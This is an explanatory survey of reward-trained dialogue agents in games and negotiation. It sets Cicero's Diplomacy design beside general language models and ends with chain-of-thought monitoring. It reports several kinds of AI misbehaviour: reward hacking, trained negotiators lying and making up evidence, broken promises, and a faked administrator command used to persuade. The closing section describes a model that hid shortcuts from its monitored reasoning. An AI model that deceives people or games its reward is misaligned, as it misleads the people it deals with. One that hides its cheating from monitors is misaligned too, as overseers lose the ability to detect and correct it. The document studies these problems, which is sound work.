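Sarkar and colleagues trained language models to play a simplified version of Among Us, in which a group of crewmates must work out which player is a hidden imposter and vote to eject them. Others have used Sotopia, a collection of role-played social situations in which each character has a private goal. These include Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Sotopia-RL*, and Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, All Roles*, who also used Werewolf, a game in which a secret team must avoid being voted out. Two teams studied haggling over a price: Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, and Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*

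| Experiment | Parameters | Reward | Protection for the language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarkar and colleagues, Among Us | 1.5 billion | Winning, finishing tasks, and making other crewmates more certain of the true imposter | KL penalty, one crewmate that doesn't learn, extra training to predict the game's text |
| Yu and colleagues, Sotopia | 7 billion | A score for each message, covering the goal, the relationship and learning new information | Imitation of GPT conversations first, several criteria in the reward |
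| Jiang and colleagues, Sotopia | 7 billion | GPT-5's scores for the whole conversation | Imitation first, early stopping |
| Jiang and colleagues, Werewolf | 4 billion | Winning or losing | Imitation first, a GPT-5 check on every message, early stopping |
| Liu and colleagues, prices | 30 billion | The buyer's share of the possible gain from a deal | Penalty for breaking the required format |
| Miceli-Barone and colleagues, prices | 8 billion | The agent's own profit | KL penalty |

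The largest gain was in haggling. Liu and colleagues gave the buyer a reward of 1 for paying no more than the seller's cost and 0 for paying its whole budget or making no deal. It could lose up to 1 point for exceeding its budget. Training raised the buyer's average reward from 0.01 to 0.77, while OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4 scored 0.40. Against GPT-5.4 as the seller, which it had never faced in training, the trained buyer scored 0.41, compared with 0.18 for GPT-5.4 as the buyer.

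During training, the buyer first learned to open with very low offers, and sellers began to walk away. It then raised its offers somewhat and made more deals. Finally it lowered them again but still closed about 90% of the possible deals, which Liu and colleagues attribute to better persuasion. In one negotiation with a budget of $56, the untrained model opened at $50 and ended up offering all $56, while the trained model opened at $10 and paid $30. Filtering the untrained model's messages would rarely produce this kind of improvement. But the offers and the words changed together, so the result doesn't show how much the words contributed.

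Miceli-Barone and colleagues separated the effect of the messages from that of the offers by removing the messages. In one test, this cut the buyer's price advantage from training from about 22% of the possible gain to about 1%, so the buyer's messages seem to have mattered a lot. A trained seller kept its better prices without messages, but the share of negotiations ending in a deal fell from 63% to 2.5%.

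Rewarding persuasive messages helped much less in Among Us, where Sarkar and colleagues report that it made a relatively small difference. Their full method won about twice as often as ordinary reinforcement learning, but most of that gain came from teaching crewmates to identify the imposter from what others said.

In Werewolf, training raised the werewolf team's win rate from about 55% to 72%. Jiang and colleagues also report that werewolves who survived to the end hid their identity in 59% of interactions, compared with 35% for those voted out. This suggests that hiding helps, but it doesn't measure how much more the model hid after training.

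Results on Sotopia depended on the judge. On its harder situations, with GPT-4o judging, Yu and colleagues' model had a goal score of 7.81 out of 10, compared with 6.76 for an imitation model. Human judges gave the new model 5.89 and an earlier method 5.41, a gap about half as large as GPT-4o's. The new model's advantage over a model rewarded only for reaching its goal was 0.60 with GPT-4o judging but only 0.09 with human judges.

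### Drift and deception in the new experiments

Language drift still happens with better base models. When Sarkar and colleagues set the KL penalty too low, their models wrote random word pieces after a few rounds of training. When all the crewmates learned together, they sometimes settled on staying silent. Only the imposter then spoke, so they voted out whoever spoke. This strategy won nearly every game at first, but it would fail against an imposter who knew about it or with a talkative crewmate. Keeping one crewmate's model fixed during training prevented the strategy.

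Jiang and colleagues had similar trouble with reward hacking, where a model earns reward without doing what its designers wanted. Their models often repeated the game's instructions or mixed several languages. Because one side always wins at Werewolf, a nonsensical message could earn reward if its writer's team won. The researchers blocked this reward when GPT-5 judged a message unnatural or badly formed, and they report that training easily failed without their safeguards.

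When the language stayed fluent, it often became less honest. Liu and colleagues' buyer said "I can go no higher" at $30, although it had another $26 to spend. Sarkar and colleagues found that crewmates often made up evidence to get the right player ejected, since the reward depended on whether other crewmates believed the message, not on whether it was true.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues measured the change with a language model that rated honesty from 0 for outright lies to 4 for helping the other side even against one's own interest. Training for profit lowered the buyer's rating by 0.35 and the seller's by up to 0.72. The KL penalty did not prevent these drops, and the messages could remain bland and pleasant. When one model learned both roles by bargaining with itself, it made fewer deals, and the two sides' combined gain fell by up to 14% of what was available.

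Yu and colleagues found less damage. Their model wrote longer messages than the imitation model and was no more toxic in their tests, but it became worse at keeping secrets. Its score for that fell from -0.09 to -0.61, on a scale where 0 is best and -10 is worst.

### Whether caution cost Cicero performance

These experiments make it likely that a reward-trained dialogue model could negotiate better than one that only imitates people, but they don't show that Meta could have built one for Diplomacy in 2022. Sarkar and colleagues' model, the closest in size to Cicero's, needed careful tuning to keep writing English. The 30-billion-parameter buyer started from a much newer model that could already follow instructions and hold a conversation.

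Bargaining games are also easier to train on than Diplomacy. A buyer talks to one seller about one price and learns the result after a few exchanges. Cicero held six private conversations at once and exchanged nearly 300 messages in a game, so it would be much harder to tell which message had led to the reward. Generating so many conversations would also take more computation.

The biggest gap in the evidence is that the trained agents negotiated and played with other language models. People judged some of the Sotopia conversations but did not take part in them. In Meta's 2017 experiment, where agents bargained over books, hats and balls, reward training raised the average score against a simulated partner but lowered it against people. Newer models may do better with people, but a high score against another model is not good evidence of that.

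## Reusing the design in other settings

Diplomacy suited Cicero's design unusually well because players write their moves in a compact notation, the rules determine exactly what happens next, and webDiplomacy had stored years of conversations along with the orders that followed them. Most real negotiations lack at least one of these features. The table lists four conditions for reusing the design, inferred from how Meta built Cicero, and a check for each that a builder could make before starting.

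| Condition | What Cicero had | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Formal actions can express the plans | Orders for both players' units | Have experts write down the actions that 200 real messages propose, and count the messages whose purpose this misses |
| A program can estimate what a plan is worth | Exact rules and a value function | Predict the results of past cases, and see whether cases with the same actions but different conversations ended differently |
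| Records link human conversations to later actions | 40,408 games | See whether a model predicts the actions better with the conversation than without it |
| Experts can recognize a bad message | A few thousand labelled messages | Have two experts label the same messages and measure how often they agree |

A sample of 200 messages is enough for a rough answer about formal actions. Meta's team checked its labels on 194 messages, which gives a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points at the final success rate of 97%. The experts should count missing purposes as well as missing actions, because a message like "How was your holiday?" proposes no action but may be the most useful one in a sales conversation.

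Cicero's team ignored the conversation when estimating value. A builder can check whether that would work in another setting by comparing cases where the actions were the same but the messages differed. If two customers got identical deliveries and one left because of a rude message, a value function that takes only deliveries as input will leave out an important factor.

Experts need to agree on the labels because a filter can't be much more reliable than the labels used to set it. It also helps if messages can be replaced quickly. Many false alarms were acceptable in Cicero because its dialogue model could write another message within half a minute.

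### A favorable case: booking deliveries

Suppose a warehouse operator wants an agent that arranges unloading times with trucking companies by e-mail. The agent's plan would be a list of bookings, such as "truck 12, dock 3, Tuesday 10:00". An ordinary scheduling program can calculate the waiting time and overtime that any set of bookings would cause, and the booking system records which changes followed which e-mails. Mistakes are easy to recognize, and a builder could create examples of them by changing "Tuesday" to "Thursday" in real e-mails, much as Meta's team swapped the names of regions.

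The agent could also choose its requests roughly as Cicero did. Suppose it predicts that a company will keep its 8:00 slot with probability 0.60, move to 10:00 with probability 0.35, and move to 5:00 with probability 0.05. Cicero's cutoff is a tenth of the top probability, which would be 0.06 in this case. The agent would therefore never ask the company to move to 5:00, however much money that would save, but it might ask it to move to 10:00.

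The value estimate is the step most likely to fail first, because the warehouse will deal with the same companies next month. Suppose moving a confirmed booking saves €40 today but makes the company 2 percentage points less likely to renew a contract worth €5,000 to the warehouse. The expected loss is €100, so the agent should leave the booking alone, but a planner that counts only today's costs would move it.

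This is the same mistake Cicero made with promises, but it is easier to fix here because a confirmed booking is a formal record. The program can treat the booking as fixed or count changing it as a €100 cost. Promises in Diplomacy are often vague, and Cicero's planner kept no list of them.

Trading has similar advantages, since an offer consists of goods, quantities and prices. *TradeWar* (2026) presents a benchmark in which language-model agents negotiate in a stylized trading environment that its creators say is not meant for real policy advice. An environment like this can supply formal actions and scores, but not human conversations. A builder who used messages between language models instead would have no reason to expect the resulting dialogue to be human-like.

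### A poor case: open-ended advice

An adviser who discusses whatever people bring up is a much worse fit for the design. If someone asks whether to give up a job to look after a sick parent, the design fails at the first step, because no list of actions captures what a good reply should do. A good adviser might mainly ask what the parent wants, or point out that the decision can wait until spring. A builder could define a few actions, such as "resign", "stay" and "ask for shorter hours", and train a model to label old conversations with them, but a plan consisting only of "ask for shorter hours" leaves nearly everything else in the reply to imitation.

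The other conditions fail too. No simulator can predict how the person will feel about the choice in five years. A builder would be tempted to use something easier to measure, such as how highly people rate the conversation. The planner would then favor advice that people like to hear. Keeping this reward away from the wording would not help much, because the problem would be in the plan itself. There are many conversations of this kind, but few come with a record of what happened next. Experts also often disagree about whether advice was bad.

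In *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) turned Cicero into an adviser that suggested moves and messages to human players based on what the players intended to do. In a dozen Diplomacy games, the advice helped novices compete with experienced players and sometimes outperform them. Gu and colleagues also report that reading the advice could help players who didn't follow it.

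A dozen games is a small sample when scores vary so much from game to game. But having a person decide what to send avoids some of Cicero's weaknesses. The player can discard a message that contradicts yesterday's and consider whether breaking a promise is worth the anger it will cause.

People can also learn from a planner that sends no messages. Markus Zijlstra, a Diplomacy expert who worked on Cicero, played against Diplodocus, Meta's agent for games without messages. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes Zijlstra's account of learning to fight for regions that are easy to defend, such as Scandinavia, even if it meant losing home centers. This helped Zijlstra keep up with the agent for much of one tournament.

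When playing Germany, Zijlstra still refuses to copy the agent's full opening, which builds fleets and leaves the border with France weak. Zijlstra suspects the opening would raise experienced players' average score but hates the idea of throwing away a promising game. A planner that maximizes average score can therefore give advice that its user reasonably rejects.

### General models in place of the special machinery

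When Cicero appeared, some readers expected that within a year or two a more general model would do the same without the special machinery. Others drew the opposite lesson. *What Does Meta AI’s Diplomacy-Winning Cicero Mean for AI?*, a commentary in Communications of the ACM subtitled "Hint: It's not all about scaling," emphasized how many connected decisions Cicero had to make, including whom to talk to, what to say and which move to play.

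General-purpose models can now make all of these decisions. For *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) wrote a program that describes the board in text, including each unit's legal moves and nearest enemies. The models exchange messages for three rounds per turn, keep a private diary and then write their orders. None of them had special training for Diplomacy, and even models with 24 billion parameters could reliably finish a game, for about $1.

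To compare models, Duffy and colleagues had each one play France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. The score adds the years survived, the supply centers held at the end and a bonus for winning early. A player who lasts until the final year, 1925, with ten centers scores 35. OpenAI's o3 averaged 41.2 and Kimi-K2 40.6, while Mistral-Small, which also has 24 billion parameters, averaged 31.1. Between 6% and 14% of the models' orders were invalid.

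Good prompts partly replaced training. Models tended to leave too many units standing still, so the team wrote increasingly aggressive prompts. With the most aggressive one, Devstral-Small won nine out of ten games as France, up from three.

These results don't show how general models would do against people. In one experiment, a model playing Turkey tried to win over six hostile players, all controlled by Mistral-Small. Pretending to issue an administrator's command worked in 31% of attempts, while ordinary lies worked in 11%. Few people would fall for the fake command, so opponents like these are a poor test of persuasion.

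Duffy and colleagues leave games with people to future work, and there seems to be no published full-press test of a general model against either people or Cicero. The forecast was right that general models would learn to play without special machinery, but it is unclear when one first matched Cicero, or whether any has. Models have improved a lot since the middle of 2025, so a current one might well win. The 24 games that Wongkamjan and colleagues ran with human players would be a good template for testing this.

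### Words that don't match the moves

General models often break their promises in Diplomacy, a weakness that Cicero's design directly addressed. Duffy and colleagues used GPT-4o to find promises in eight games per model and compare them with the next set of orders. The models broke between 35% and 51% of their promises on average. The table shows how the rate varied by type of promise.

| Model | Broken promises to stay neutral | Broken promises of support |
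|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.4% | 65.8% |
| Mistral-Small | 23.2% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3 | 25.3% | 74.4% |
| Kimi-K2 | 29.9% | 71.8% |

Models may keep promises of neutrality more often than promises of support largely because support is harder to carry out. A player can stay neutral by doing nothing, but a support order must exactly match another player's move. Duffy and colleagues found that untrained models rarely used support orders and often got them wrong, so some apparent betrayals may have been failed attempts to help. This explanation is simpler than the one they suggest, which is that models keep promises that demand little of them and break those that limit their freedom.

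These figures aren't directly comparable with Cicero's 0.76%, which is a share of all its messages to people, including those that promised nothing. But a general model that writes its messages before its orders lacks Cicero's mechanism for matching the two, unless a developer adds one.

### Cheaper ways to sound human and choose moves

A general model also negotiates differently from people. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) compared models and people on eight tactics, including discussing moves, giving reasons, building rapport, apologizing and reassuring. They took 1,000 negotiation phases from human games and had three models reply in place of one player. Another model labeled the tactics in each message.

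For each model, the team calculated how often it used each tactic per sentence. If $m$ is the list of eight rates for a model and $h$ the list for people, the cosine distance is

$$1 - \frac{m \cdot h}{\|m\|\,\|h\|}.$$

This measure compares the mix of tactics but not how often they are used. A model that used every tactic twice as often as people do would have a distance of zero, so Li and colleagues also measured the ordinary distance between the two lists. The model furthest from people was an 8-billion-parameter model trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1. The team suspects that a focus on mathematics and programming made it worse at imitating negotiation.

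They then trained the models further on 18,420 turns of human dialogue, far less than Cicero's dialogue model needed. This brought all three slightly closer to people, with reported improvements in cosine distance of 2.2% for the model that had been furthest away and 0.7% for the closest one, which had 24 billion parameters. The models became more like people in how they built rapport, gave compliments and apologized, but still differed noticeably in how they reassured others and shared personal thoughts.

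The training data came only from phases in which the player went on to gain supply centers, so game results had some influence on the text even though people wrote every message. The formula for filtering also applies here. If half of all messages met this requirement, training only on those would shift a perfect imitator by at most 0.69 nats per message on average.

It is unclear whether this selection taught the models to negotiate better. In the human games, all eight tactics correlated positively with gaining centers, most strongly discussing moves (0.24), but players who are doing well may have more to discuss. Li and colleagues did not test whether the retrained models won more games.

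Others have replaced the part that chooses moves. Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *DipLLM*, trained a language model to play without messages by choosing an order for one unit at a time:

$$\pi(a^1, \dots, a^D \mid s) = \prod_{d=1}^{D} \pi(a^d \mid s, a^1, \dots, a^{d-1}).$$

Here $s$ is the position and $a^d$ is the order for unit $d$. Five units with 26 possible orders apiece have almost 12 million combinations, but the model makes only five choices, each among 26 orders. Since each choice takes the earlier ones into account, the model can still coordinate the units.

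Both this decomposition and the training were necessary. Against six copies of DipNet, an older imitation agent, an untrained language model choosing all its orders at once scored 0.2%. Choosing orders one unit at a time raised this to 9.9%, and training raised it to 29.4%. In a mixed group of agents, DipLLM scored 23.0% and Cicero's move-choosing network scored 20.8% when neither searched ahead during the game. DipLLM also won more than an even share of games against six copies of Cicero that searched ahead.

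Xu and colleagues say they trained DipLLM with only 1.5% of the data Cicero required, but they estimated Cicero's data from the number of graphics processors Meta used. Their training data came from piKL, which searched for good moves in games played by DipNet. DipLLM therefore needs less computation for planning during a game, but it still depends on a planner and a value function beforehand. Players don't talk in these games, so the result isn't evidence about dialogue.

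A builder could combine these advances into a simpler version of Cicero. A planner would choose the moves, a general model would receive the plan in its instructions and write the message, and another model would check that the message matched the plan. This could avoid having to infer a plan for millions of human messages. The condition about human conversations has therefore become easier to meet since 2022, but a builder still needs formal actions and a way to value them.

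But the check would be imperfect. When Duffy and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the same 50 messages three times at different settings, its answers agreed 84% of the time. Much of that agreement would occur by chance, and the answers reached only half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

Using a general model also gives up part of what made Cicero unusual, which is that its dialogue model wasn't trained on reward. Companies usually train general models on reward, including ratings of their text, before releasing them. A builder who then keeps game reward away from the model can prevent further drift from human-like language but can't undo the drift that earlier training caused.

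### Does keeping reward off text help elsewhere?

Developers of reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, also have reason to be careful about what they reward. They read this text to find out whether a model is cheating, and a model that loses reward for mentioning cheating may stop mentioning it but keep cheating.

Google discovered by accident how a model can respond when a penalty for taking shortcuts also applies to its written reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026) describe the training run in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, and Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions that suggested shortcuts became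 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The 61% figure counts words, so it does not mean the model mentioned 61% fewer shortcuts. Suppose the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, in line with the features of the solutions. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, the model mentioned about 89 and did not mention about 11. By the end there would be 126, of which it mentioned about 80 and did not mention about 46. Unmentioned shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell by only about a tenth.

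In a similar run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, words about shortcuts appeared about as often throughout. The penalty therefore probably caused those words to disappear from the reasoning in the other run, though some other difference between the two runs could be the cause.

Cicero's value filter offers a partial analogy, since it suppressed messages about an attack without stopping the attack. The comparison does not come from Google. According to Zijlstra, Cicero often stopped writing to a player once it had decided to betray them, because the filter had rejected every honest message. At the start of the next turn it would write something like "Sorry, I didn't see your message in time". Players often accepted this and kept working with Cicero, as long as it didn't use the excuse too often.

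Zijlstra's explanation doesn't quite fit the published design, in which the value filter discarded only three of eight candidate messages. The other filters or the message scheduler may have caused some of the silence. Dharna and colleagues present the behavior as something Cicero learned to exploit, but the dialogue model received no reward when the excuse worked. Zijlstra more plausibly suggests that the model was imitating people, who often write such excuses after a silence.

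Google's penalty changed the model itself, so builders could no longer read the missing admissions. Cicero's filter, by contrast, left the dialogue model unchanged. A builder who logs the rejected messages can still read them, and can switch the filter off to compare. Cicero's builders could also record its explicit plan instead of inferring its next move from its messages.

Not penalizing the reasoning directly is a weaker protection than Cicero had, because a reasoning model usually writes its reasoning and its answer with the same network, so rewarding the answer also changes how it reasons. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning can increase models' control over their written reasoning. That could make it easier for a model to leave things out.

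Rewarding one kind of text can also affect another. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined a general model trained on full-press Diplomacy with a small reward for each message it sent. The model learned to send duplicate messages for the reward, and it also began to write duplicate entries in its private diary, even though these weren't rewarded. Developers who reward a model's messages may therefore also change its private reasoning, even if they don't reward that reasoning directly. Cicero avoided this problem because its dialogue model was separate.
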